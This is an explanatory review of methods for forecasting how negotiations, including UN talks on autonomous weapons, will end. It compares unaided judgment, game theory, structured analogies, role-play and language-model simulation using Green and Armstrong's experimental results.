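# Forecasting how international negotiations over AI rules will end: the evidence for each method

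## What it takes to forecast a negotiation

Forecasting a negotiation means stating, before the parties finish bargaining, what they will decide. People forecast pay disputes, takeovers, trade deals and wars. They now also forecast negotiations over artificial intelligence (AI), because governments are bargaining over treaties on its use, exports of the chips that run it and technical standards for its makers. The methods range from a diplomat's judgment to mathematical models of bargaining and simulations in which people, or AI language models, act out the talks. Researchers have tested many of these methods, but almost always on conflicts unrelated to AI.

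### One negotiation, several outcomes

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, will produce a binding treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In November, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), those states gave a group of governmental experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

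Suppose a forecaster had predicted in October that the states would reach agreement. They adopted a final document, and the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the same meeting had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the October forecast was right depends on what the forecaster meant by agreement.

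Predicting whether negotiators will reach an agreement is different from predicting what it will contain. Løvold (2026), a civil-society critic, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at one stage on the last night of the talks, delegates had before them a text on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Neither "binding" nor "non-binding" alone would have been a correct forecast of that text.

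Which states join also matters. Jurist cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. If those states left the CCW and concluded a treaty among themselves, the forecast "there will be a binding treaty" would come true even if the United States and Russia, which opposed a binding mandate in November, stayed out. If states adopt a protocol in 2031, a forecast of adoption "by the end of 2028" will be wrong, but a forecast of "eventually" will be right, and a forecast with no date can never be proved wrong. A treaty binds a state only once it has entered into force and that state has consented to it, which may happen years after the signing or never.

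To forecast a combined outcome, multiply the probabilities for these questions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that the CCW states agree on a text by the end of 2028, a 30% chance that, if they do, the text is a binding protocol, and a 20% chance that the United States joins such a protocol. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 4%. One forecaster can therefore call an agreement likely and another can call a binding treaty with American participation very unlikely without disagreeing.

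Which of these questions is hardest depends partly on who decides. In treaty talks, states adopt a text by consensus or majority vote, depending on the forum, and each state then decides whether to join. A government imposes export controls alone, under its own law, although it often bargains with allies, its own companies and the target country before and after doing so. In standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, committees of technical experts revise a draft until no sustained opposition remains, and the national members then vote on it.

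### How each method produces a forecast

**Unaided judgment** is a forecast that someone makes by thinking about the situation, with no formal procedure, scoring or averaging. Most organisations use it. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green describes his experiment, in which participants read a short account of a dispute and ticked the decision they thought most likely. Even people close to a negotiation can disagree about it. On the last scheduled day of UN talks in Geneva, one diplomat saw positions converging and another called them "very, very entrenched", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

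**Game theory** is the mathematical study of choices in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. An analyst specifies the players, their options and what each player gains from every combination of choices, then looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Green tested something looser, which he defined as "what game theorists do when faced with practical forecasting problems". His participants could use any approach, and there is no evidence that they built formal models.

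**Bargaining models** calculate a predicted outcome from analysts' estimates of each party's position, influence and salience. A party's position is the outcome it demands, placed on a scale from 0 to 100, and its salience is how much it cares about this issue relative to others. The simplest version predicts the average position, with each party weighted by influence times salience. If one state demands 100, with influence 60 and salience 0.5, and another demands 20, with influence 50 and salience 1, their weights are 30 and 50. The predicted settlement is then (100 × 30 + 20 × 50) ÷ 80, which is 50. More elaborate versions simulate rounds of offers and concessions.

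**Structured analogies** draw on similar past cases. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes the procedure. An administrator describes the target situation and recruits experts, preferably five or more. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates how similar each is to the target, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. The administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, for example by taking the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar. The rule makes the prediction because Green and Armstrong assumed that experts have useful knowledge but process complex information unreliably.

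In **simulated interaction**, a form of role-play, each participant receives one role, reads a description of the conflict, and negotiates with the holders of the other roles until they decide or run out of time. Their decision is the forecast. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) examined a different method, in which one person imagines each party's point of view without acting anything out.

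**Wargames** also put people into roles. Players make decisions in a conflict scenario, and an umpire or a set of rules determines the consequences. Organisers usually run wargames to explore a problem or train staff, so a game's outcome is not a forecast unless someone declares beforehand that it will be.

**Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets** collect probabilities from many people. In a tournament, participants estimate how likely an event is to happen by a given date, and the organisers score them afterwards. The average of many experts' separate estimates is a collective expert forecast. In a market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if the event happens, and observers read a price of 12 cents as a probability of roughly 12%.

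**Language-model simulation** replaces the human players with language models instructed to act as governments or companies. Researchers let these agents exchange proposals and record the outcome. The method extends to domestic rules. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, a test set of 1,260 AI policies for which models must predict, among other things, whether each policy will pass.

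### Three ways of measuring accuracy

The experiments on role-play and analogies measure accuracy as the percentage of forecasts that are correct. If 20 people predict a dispute with four possible outcomes and 8 of them choose the right one, accuracy is 40%. This should be compared with chance accuracy, the share that would be right if people picked at random from the list. Chance accuracy is 25% with four options, so 40% is an improvement, but it would be worse than chance with two options, where chance accuracy is 50%. Researchers sometimes report the reduction in error instead. If one method is right 30% of the time and another 65%, the second halves the share of wrong forecasts, from 70% to 35%.

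This measure's weak point is that someone has to write the list of options and decide which of them came true. One of Green's cases concerned a manufacturer's proposal to sell appliances through a supermarket chain, and one option amounted to "either A or B". Green first counted that answer as correct and later as half correct, which lowered the game theorists' score on that case from 31% to 23% although no forecast had changed. In a follow-up study, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green asked five raters to score from 0 to 10 how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and to give a 10 to any option that matched the actual decision. For three of the eight conflicts, no option got a 10 from a majority of the raters. Writing and scoring the options is likely to be harder for a diplomatic text full of qualifications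 than for a pay settlement.

Chance is also an easy standard to beat. The CCW states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without adopting binding rules, so a person who predicted "no binding protocol this year" every year would have been right each time without any insight into when the pattern might break. A harder standard is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases.

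Tests of bargaining models more often report the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual outcomes on the numerical scale. Suppose a model predicts 40, 60 and 55 on three issues, each measured on a 100-point scale, and the parties settle at 50, 40 and 60. The errors are 10, 20 and 5, and their mean is about 11.7. Someone who knew nothing about the parties and predicted 50 for every issue would have had errors of 0, 10 and 10, with a mean of about 6.7. Negotiations often end near the middle of the scale, so a small error alone does not show skill. The size of the error also depends on how the scale was built, such as whether a non-binding declaration was placed at 50 or at 30.

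The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90%, 70% and 20% to three events that all occur has squared gaps of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, and a Brier score of about 0.25. Answering 50% every time also scores 0.25, so one confident mistake has cancelled the benefit of two good forecasts. The choice of questions again affects the score. If only one in twenty of the listed events happens, a person who answers 5% to every question will score just under 0.05, which looks excellent.

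Nobody can convert these measures into one another. Suppose the CCW talks end in a non-binding text, which analysts place at 50 on their scale. A model that predicted 60 has an error of only 10, but if everything above 55 counts as "binding", the same prediction is wrong on a list of options. Or suppose a forecaster gave 45% to a non-binding text, 30% to no text and 25% to a binding one. Her most likely outcome happened, so she scores 100% on percent correct. But on the question "will there be a non-binding text?" her Brier score is 0.55 squared, or 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50%. So 60% correct in one study, an error of 12 points in a second and a Brier score of 0.15 in a third cannot be ranked. The cases also differ in difficulty. A fair comparison needs the same cases and the same measure for every method, which is why Green gave his judges, game theorists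 and role-players identical descriptions and identical lists of options.

### Past cases and advance forecasts

Most of the experiments used conflicts that had already ended, which lets researchers score forecasts immediately and run the same case with hundreds of people. But a participant may recognise the case and recall how it ended, so researchers disguise it. For example, they presented a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates as a dispute between unnamed neighbours. They also ask participants whether they recognise the situation. Green excluded one game theorist's response for this reason in the 2002 study, and Green and Armstrong excluded eight responses in their work on analogies. This check works only if participants notice that they know the case and admit it.

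Hindsight can also bias the case descriptions, because a writer who knows how the conflict ended may unintentionally select facts that point to that outcome. For six of the eight conflicts in Green's 2005 article, researchers drew up the list of possible decisions after the conflict was over. A forecaster facing a live negotiation has no such list, and the actual outcome may be one nobody has thought of. Green asked for more research on conflicts that are still unresolved.

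Disguise would arguably fail altogether for AI negotiations, because few arms control experts would be fooled by an account of 128 unnamed states discussing an unnamed weapon. The problem is harder with language models, because the outcome may be in their training data. PolicyCast gives models only evidence that dates from before each decision. This keeps the outcome out of the prompt, but a model may still have learned it in training unless the decision came after that training ended.

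A forecast published before the talks end avoids all of this, but such forecasts are few, and the outcome can take years to arrive. Forecasters also choose which predictions to publish and which to remind people of later, and many predictions are too vague to score. Green and Armstrong's outcome options had no dates, which does little harm when the conflict is over but would make a live forecast very hard to mark wrong. A usable forecast for the CCW would be something like "a 7% chance that the member states adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 31 December 2028", which anyone could check after that date. Even then, nobody could judge the method from that one result, since events with a 7% probability should happen about one time in fourteen.

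## Experiments comparing experts, game theorists and role-players

Most of the evidence that role-play can forecast conflicts comes from J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, who began testing it in the 1970s, and Kesten Green, who took up the work around 2000. Their experimental design hardly changed. Unaided judges and role-players worked from the same short, disguised description of a real conflict and the same list of possible decisions.

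Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) collected the results for five conflicts. The role-players' decisions matched the real ones in 56% of 143 forecasts. People who only gave an opinion were right in 16% of 172 forecasts, below the 25% expected from picking at random. One of the conflicts, taken from Armstrong and Hutcherson's *Predicting The Outcome of Marketing Negotiations* (1989), was a contract negotiation between a journal's editors and its publisher. The real talks broke down, as did 42% of the role-plays, but only 12% of the people giving opinions expected that. Armstrong was one of the negotiators and had been confident of a deal.

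For another of the five, the forecast was made before the outcome was known. In early 1982 the players' union of the National Football League said it would demand 55% of the clubs' gross revenue. Armstrong and his assistants wrote their description from press reports of 1 February, before negotiations began, and 60% of the role-play forecasts were for a strike. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* published Armstrong's prediction on 8 July, and the players later went on strike. An insurance company had been selling strike cover based on a much lower probability.

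### How to run a simulated interaction

A nurses' pay dispute that Green used in his 2002 experiment has five roles: two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each player first reads a description of one role and agrees to keep to it until the end. The organiser then hands out the description of the dispute. The order matters because people interpret facts through their role. Armstrong cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues on a law case, in which 47 pairs read their roles before the facts and 47 pairs read them afterwards. The two groups' negotiations ended differently.

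The players then form groups of five, put on name badges, introduce themselves in character and agree when and where to meet. They may improvise and talk privately, as long as they stay in character and keep to the description. In the nurses' case, Green required the two sides to accept the mediator if they had not settled within 30 minutes, because a new employment law had a similar effect on the real parties.

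Most sessions end within an hour. Each player then separately writes down what the group decided and matches it to the list of options. If the group has not finished, the players write what they think it would have decided. Green ran two groups of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators, and neither had settled after an hour and a half. He counted their written guesses as forecasts, and both were right. So a few of the forecasts credited to simulated interaction are judgments by people who had just been negotiating.

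One session gives one observation, so the organiser repeats the exercise with new groups. If four out of five sessions end in a strike, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, five of them using a second description written by someone else, because the wording can push players towards an outcome. He also advises finding players who resemble the real parties if that is cheap, though he found little evidence that it matters. Green tried this for a dispute among a steel company's managers, giving the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to students who were good with numbers. Five of the eight groups cast this way predicted correctly, compared with five of the nine others.

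Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts would take the equivalent of 50 hours of an expert's time, about the same as ten forecasts by game theorists. Forty of those hours would go into writing the description of the situation, which every method needs.

### Results for six conflicts, then eight

Green's first experiment added game theorists to the comparison. He emailed 558 of them, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 sent back forecasts. Across six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for people using unaided judgment, 64% for role-players and 27% for random guessing.

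The game theorists' lead over unaided judgment came from a single case, a drug company's decision about a dangerous product called Panalba. Armstrong (2002) removed that case in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* because its role-players had no opponent to negotiate with. On the remaining five cases, game theorists scored 28% and unaided judges 27%, while role-players still scored 61%.

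Several commentators suspected that Green had picked conflicts to which game theory was poorly suited. In response, he looked up the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to predict, which included civil unrest, an established firm's response to a new competitor, disputes over a shared resource, and rivalry among a few parties who know each other and interact repeatedly. He then added three conflicts to match: an employee's grievance over her pay grade, the takeover of an American telephone company, and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over river water. Game theorists got 39% right on these, compared with 26% on the earlier five, though Green had by then tightened the scoring slightly. Simulated interaction scored 63%.

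The table gives the combined results from Green's 2005 article, as the percentage of correct forecasts with the number of forecasts in brackets. The novices are students who used unaided judgment. The last row, Panalba, comes from the 2002 experiment and is not included in the averages.

| Conflict | Chance | Novices | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in at a museum | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
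| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Iraq–Syria water dispute | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
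| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| **Average of the eight** | **28** | **31 (354)** | **31 (101)** | **62 (105)** |
| Panalba (role-play without an opponent) | 20 | 34 (68) | 84 (19) | 76 (83) |

Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 times. The results for individual conflicts are much less reliable, because most of the game theorists' and role-players' figures are based on fewer than 20 forecasts.

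A manager or a ministry would probably run several sessions and take the most common result. On that basis, simulated interaction was right in seven of the eight conflicts and the game theorists in three. Simulated interaction was wrong only on the artists' sit-in, in which the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands. The role-players' most common result there was a decision close to the real one. Green also compared the methods by their usefulness ratings, which give some credit to forecasts that were nearly right. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6 out of 10 and the game theorists 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for options picked at random.

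Few people expect these results. Before giving talks, Green and Armstrong asked their audiences how accurate each method would be. The 77 people who gave usable answers included academics, police educators and conflict management practitioners. Their median guesses were 30% for novices, 40% for simulated interaction with novices and 50% for game theorists. Green and Armstrong had told them that guessing at random would be right 28% of the time, and discarded any response with a lower figure. This may have raised the medians a little but would hardly have changed the ranking.

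Such expectations can lead organisations to ignore a good forecast. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors before the government split up the dominant generator. The players behaved so differently from how the executives expected rivals to act that the company disregarded the exercise. A manager later told Green that the role-play had predicted what happened. This is one manager's recollection, and companies that were right to ignore a role-play have less reason to talk about it.

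### The water dispute and the drug company

The water dispute is the only one of these conflicts that was between states, so it is the closest to bargaining over AI. By 1975 Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Iraq depended on the river for almost all its water and threatened to bomb the dam. Both countries were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union, and their troops were massing on the border when Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate. Participants chose from three outcomes: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria voluntarily releases more water, which is what happened.

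Every method did well. Novices were right 51% of the time, game theorists 75% and simulated interaction 90%. One reason may be that two of the three options were acts of war, so anyone who assumed that governments usually avoid war would have chosen correctly. The 15-point gap between game theorists and role-players was the narrowest of the eight, and the samples were small: game theorists got six of eight forecasts right and role-players nine of ten. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance alone would put simulated interaction at least that far ahead about 40% of the time.

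The water dispute was also one of the three conflicts in which most of the usefulness raters thought no option fully matched the decision. One rater objected that the option Green had counted as correct implied Syria would release enough water to meet Iraq's needs, which the real decision did not state. In a negotiation over AI, that kind of detail might be what a forecaster most wants to know.

Panalba was the one conflict in which game theorists beat role-players. Medical scientists had unanimously concluded that Upjohn, an American drug company, should withdraw the drug Panalba, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then recommended that it do so. Seven players took the roles of Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to choose one of five responses, ranging from destroying all stocks at once to marketing the drug as hard as possible while fighting a ban through legal and political action.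 Upjohn in fact fought the ban. Armstrong ran the exercise with 83 groups in 12 countries. None withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to fight. Game theorists' forecasts were right 84% of the time, compared with 34% for unaided forecasts.

Green took a possible explanation from the economist Herbert Gintis, who argues that people behave like the self-interested actors of economic theory in anonymous markets but quite differently when they deal with each other strategically. Upjohn's board never had to meet its customers or the FDA face to face, while the other conflicts involved people who met, argued and in most cases had to go on working together. If Gintis is right, analysts should do best when a party decides alone and knows what it wants. Those conditions fit a government imposing export controls better than a treaty conference, but one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

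The Panalba case calls for caution for two reasons. Armstrong wrote that he had made up some details "to make the extreme nature of this case obvious", so the description was not simply a disguised version of the facts. He also changed how he used the case. In 2001 he listed it separately, as role-play without interaction, but still included it in the average that favoured role-play. He dropped it from the comparison in 2002, after the game theorists had forecast it most accurately. His reason is a good one, because a case in which nobody interacts cannot show the value of a method based on interaction, but he gave it after seeing the result.

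### Expertise, imagination and interaction

Game theorists understand strategy in general but may have no experience of actual conflicts, such as pay negotiations, so Green and Armstrong also tested people who had that experience. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by these experts with 169 by novices, all made using unaided judgment. The experts were only slightly more accurate, and neither group did much better than guessing. Green and Armstrong also found that experts forecast the same conflicts more accurately when they used structured analogies.

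Green and Armstrong tested whether role thinking, in which people only imagine each party's view, improves forecasts. Negotiators are often advised to think this way. The study collected 101 forecasts from 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom it counted as experts, and 107 from 103 novices, who were second-year students of organisational behaviour. Over nine conflicts, the experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for chance. When groups of novices took the same roles and negotiated with each other, they were right 60% of the time. One version of the abstract describes the effect of role thinking as a lack of improvement, and the version published in 2011 describes it as a small improvement. Either description is defensible, since accuracy was three to five percentage points above chance.

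In an earlier study with a similar result, Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people in the supermarket and artists' cases and asked them to discuss the situation from the decision makers' point of view. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had no role descriptions, so neither knowing the roles nor discussing them with a partner on the same side helped. Predictions improved only when people faced someone who wanted something different.

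Armstrong's explanation is that a negotiation is a chain of offers and reactions, and a forecaster has to get each step roughly right to predict the outcome. If five moves matter and an analyst can predict each with 80% accuracy, the chance of predicting all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A role-player, by contrast, only has to respond to the current offer, and the other players supply the next move.

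This explanation does not fit the Panalba boards, which predicted well without an opponent. Their case suggests that playing a role changes what people are willing to do. Only 2% of 71 people with no assigned role said they personally would keep marketing the drug and fight the ban. Other researchers asked 44 individuals to imagine being a board member who had to send in a vote, and 39% voted to withdraw the drug. When the same researchers had people play the board together, no board withdrew it. Deciding in a group, with a company's interests to defend, apparently made people less willing to withdraw the drug than imagining the role did.

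George Wright, a researcher on expert judgment, offered another explanation in 2002. According to the summary in *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), he drew on research into the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing each other's reasons, and seeing those reasons is what improves accuracy. Role-players similarly hear the other side's arguments. Wright also suggested that people have useful experience of disputes but don't see its relevance until they take part in a role-play. If so, older and more experienced players should forecast better than students. The two groups of professionals in the nurses' dispute are far too few to test this.

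### Were the experiments fair to game theory?

The most important objection is that Green tested game theorists rather than game theory. He asked them how they had reached each prediction, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 for evidence that the forecaster knew game theory and had applied it. The average ratings were 2.6 for knowledge and 2.2 for application. Forecasts with higher knowledge ratings were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the direction critics would expect.

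Green replied that the participants knew he was testing game theory, and that if they did not use it, they must have thought it unhelpful or too much trouble. His reply fairly describes what a client gets by asking a game theorist for a quick opinion, but it does not show what a carefully built model would have predicted. In 2005 Green conceded that one could plausibly say game theory itself had not been formally tested, and he suggested a study that would require participants to supply their models. Nobody asked these game theorists to run formal bargaining models, which have a separate forecasting record.

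In the first experiment the game theorists were also unpaid and spent little time on each conflict, nearly 40 minutes on average. Green asked 12 of them whether more time would have changed their answers, and nine said no. Those who spent longer were not clearly more accurate in 2002, and in the combined data they were slightly less accurate. But this compares people who spent 20 minutes with people who spent an hour, and specifying the players, their options and their payoffs in a real dispute could take days.

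Fewer than 4% of the game theorists Green contacted took part. Of the 90 who explained their refusal, 72 said they were too busy. Six thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to such problems, and one of them wrote that his aim was to help a player act optimally and "not to predict what shall happen here". Armstrong argued that self-selection helped game theory, since the most interested and capable people would volunteer. Perhaps it did, although those who refused because they saw the limits of their method may also have had good judgment. The sample of unaided judges was no better, because fewer than 10% of the students Green asked to do the task in their own time returned a completed form.

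Using students as role-players probably put role-play at a disadvantage. The students had no experience of the disputes, and some complained that they had too little time. Armstrong added that some may not have taken the exercise seriously, whereas the game theorists had given their names and had a professional reason to do well. The experiments with novice forecasters count against the objection that ignorance helped the students by leaving them free of wrong theories. In those experiments, equally ignorant students who only thought about the conflicts did no better than the game theorists.

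In commentaries printed alongside Green's first article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Erev, Roth and colleagues (2002, *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models*) and, separately, Paul Goodwin suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better than others. Green responded by adding three conflicts in 2005. The results partly support the suggestion, since game theorists scored 75% on the water dispute. But they scored zero on the takeover, which was also a type of conflict that Green had matched to their stated preferences. Nobody in this exchange had a rule for recognising beforehand which conflicts suit game theory.

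Gary Bolton, an economist, objected that designing a role-play well requires game theory, because someone must decide who takes part and what they can do. This is true to a point, but Green gave the game theorists the same roles and options as the role-players, so they benefited from that design too. Bolton later supplied forecasts for the follow-up experiment. Wright, who was less hostile, thought game theory was of limited use for one-off real-world conflicts, and better at predicting how markets behave in general and how people play abstract laboratory games. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that none of the commentators' concerns threatened his conclusion, and that a replication by advocates of game theory would be valuable.

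### How far the results reach

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers did not draw them at random. Armstrong himself warned that researchers may choose past conflicts whose outcomes would surprise an expert, which would make unaided judgment look bad. The table gives some reason to think this happened. In the three conflicts that Armstrong first used (the artists, the footballers and the supermarket), novices averaged 11%, so far below chance accuracy of 25% that they must have been drawn to the wrong answers. In the five that Green compiled, novices averaged 43%, well above chance. Simulated interaction beat novices by 44 percentage points in Armstrong's cases and by 23 in Green's.

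Role-play's lead remains large, and it shrinks less in relative terms. Role-play cut the share of wrong forecasts by about half in Armstrong's three conflicts and by about 40% in Green's five. In a similar check in 2002, Armstrong compared the three conflicts that unaided judges had found easiest with the three they had found hardest, and the error reductions were almost the same. The objection also does not apply to the football dispute, because nobody knew its outcome when Armstrong chose it. So the choice of cases may exaggerate how poor unaided judgment is, but it probably does not explain all of role-play's advantage.

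The researchers wrote most of the lists of options after the conflicts were over. This did less harm to the comparison between methods than to the absolute figures, because every method used the same list. But the way a list divides up the possible outcomes can still determine which method scores best. For the football dispute, Green distinguished short, medium and long strikes, and counted only a long strike as correct. By that standard 29% of the game theorists were right, but 88% had predicted a strike of some length. Armstrong described the same role-plays with three options instead of four and wrote that 60% led to a strike, without giving its length. If he meant any strike, the game theorists did better than the role-players at predicting whether there would be a strike, which is what the insurance company needed to know.

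The number of parties is a more serious limit for forecasting treaty negotiations. Nearly all these conflicts had two sides, and the largest simulation had ten players, all of them managers of one steel company. Armstrong expected the method to work best with two parties. He reported one case with many, the mock conventions that students at Washington and Lee University have staged since 1908 to predict whom the party out of the White House will nominate for president. Up to 1984 they were right 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times.

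A simulation of the talks on autonomous weapons would have to group 128 states into a few blocs. Whoever chose the blocs would be deciding in advance which governments stick together, which is often what a forecaster wants to find out. Real delegates also follow instructions from their ministries and may have to wait for approval from their capitals before conceding a point, whereas a student who plays a whole government can concede it in an hour. None of the experiments had players take instructions from an outside ministry, although the negotiators in the football and nurses' disputes did act for larger groups.

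All the comparisons between role-play and game theorists come from one small research group. Armstrong ran the original role-plays, and 36 of the 105 simulated-interaction forecasts in the combined results come from his studies. He expected reviewers to reject Green's first article because its findings were unwelcome, so he told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept it subject to reasonable responses to any substantive concerns. He then wrote a favourable assessment of it for the same issue. Armstrong disclosed all this, and Green published his materials and the game theorists' explanations, so there is no sign of concealment. But both men expected role-play to do better, and they ran the sessions. Armstrong acknowledged the risk that participants might behave as the experimenters hoped, but thought it was small. He said that someone who believed in game theory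 should repeat the work.

There is no known independent replication. The economics index IDEAS lists eight works that cite Armstrong's 2002 commentary, and none of their titles suggests a repeat of the experiment. The closest studies, by Dilek Önkal and colleagues, address the different question of whether assigning roles within a forecasting group affects its accuracy. A replication that cites other papers may exist. Until one is found, the figure of about 60% for simulated interaction is what its proponents achieved on conflicts they selected, most of them between two parties.

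## Experiments on structured analogies

Other researchers have tested structured analogies, in which experts supply similar past cases and a fixed rule turns them into a forecast. Experts working alone took a median of 30 minutes, and nobody had to bring a group together. But the method was less accurate than simulated interaction on the same eight conflicts, and the later tests left out the rule.

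### From past cases to a forecast

The administrator writes a description of the dispute with advice from unbiased people, or from people with opposing biases. On a one-page questionnaire, each expert lists similar cases, says how they know about each one, notes how it resembles and differs from the dispute, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the dispute. The rule is to forecast the outcome matched to the most similar case.

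Green and Armstrong reproduce a completed questionnaire for the telephone company takeover. The expert named a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had the highest rating and matched the outcome "takeover at or close to the original offer", so that outcome is the forecast under the rule. If two cases tie for the highest rating, the administrator chooses the outcome with more support from the expert's analogies as a whole.

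Green and Armstrong doubted that experts process complex information reliably, so the experts do not take the last step themselves. The search for cases is structured because Green and Armstrong also suspected that people left to themselves rush to a forecast, find one analogy that supports it and stop looking. Their example is an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. American officials approved it after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

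Psychologists describe the same weakness. According to *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025), people tend to recall cases that resemble the current one on the surface, for instance because both concern a weapon, and may miss cases with the same underlying structure, such as a few powerful states blocking what a majority wants. They may also settle for the first satisfactory case. Comparing several cases makes people better at noticing structure, which is a reason to ask for more than one.

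Green and Armstrong also asked the experts for their own forecasts after they had listed their cases, to check whether the rule was more accurate. The experts' forecasts were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule. The experts contradicted their own analogies 22 times. They were right in 25% of those forecasts, and the rule would have been right in 45%, a difference of only four or five forecasts.

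### How one case can change the answer

Suppose three countries are negotiating over a shared fishery, and the talks can end in a binding quota, a voluntary quota or no agreement. An expert lists three invented cases:

| Past case | Similarity | Outcome it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Herring talks | 7 | Voluntary quota |
| River-water talks | 6 | No agreement |
| Timber talks | 4 | No agreement |

The expert rates the herring talks as the most similar, so the forecast is a voluntary quota. If she lowers the herring talks' rating from 7 to 5, the forecast becomes no agreement, although nothing about the fishery has changed. If she keeps the 7 but remembers tuna talks that produced a binding quota and rates them 8, the forecast becomes a binding quota.

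A different rule would add up the ratings for each outcome. "No agreement" then leads by 10 to 7 from the start and stays ahead after either change. This steadier rule resembles the similarity-weighted averages that the review *Forecasting* (2020) describes as usual. But when Green and Armstrong tried four rules that combined all 210 analogies in their data, accuracy was only 39% or 40%. Administrators have to choose a rule before seeing the cases; otherwise they can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Using five or more experts also helps, because one changed rating then affects only one of several forecasts.

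### Results for the eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong emailed specialists in conflict management, forecasting, industrial relations and foreign policy. Just over 1% of those on the mailing lists replied, and 66 experts took part. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. The last column shows how many of the "unaided" forecasts came from experts who were asked for analogies but could not think of any.

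| Conflict | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies | Unaided because no analogy came to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 0 (8) | 8 (12) | 8 of 8 |
| Dutch artists' sit-in | 10 (20) | 27 (11) | 7 of 20 |
| American football players' pay | 18 (11) | 57 (14) | 2 of 11 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 31 (13) | 36 (14) | 5 of 13 |
| Steel company investment | 36 (14) | 38 (8) | 6 of 14 |
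| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 38 (17) | 50 (12) | 5 of 17 |
| Iraq–Syria water dispute | 50 (8) | 92 (12) | 8 of 8 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 73 (15) | 57 (14) | 3 of 15 |
| **Average** | **32 (106)** | **46 (97)** | **44 of 106** |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts and cut the share of wrong forecasts by 21%. If the two methods were equally good, a lead this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

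Green and Armstrong counted the 44 forecasts in the last column as unaided because these experts had not used any analogies. They argued that this favoured unaided judgment, since the 44 forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones. But people who can recall a similar case may know more about such disputes than people who cannot, which complicates the comparison. The water dispute was the only conflict between states, and analogies had their largest lead there. Every unaided forecast of that dispute came from someone who had tried to think of an analogy and failed.

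A fairer comparison counts everyone who was asked to use analogies, including those who named none. This is possible for the six conflicts in which some experts were asked only for a forecast. Calculated from the published percentages, accuracy was about 43% for experts asked to use analogies and about 32% for those asked only for a forecast. Most of the advantage remains, though Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random.

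### Who reached 60%?

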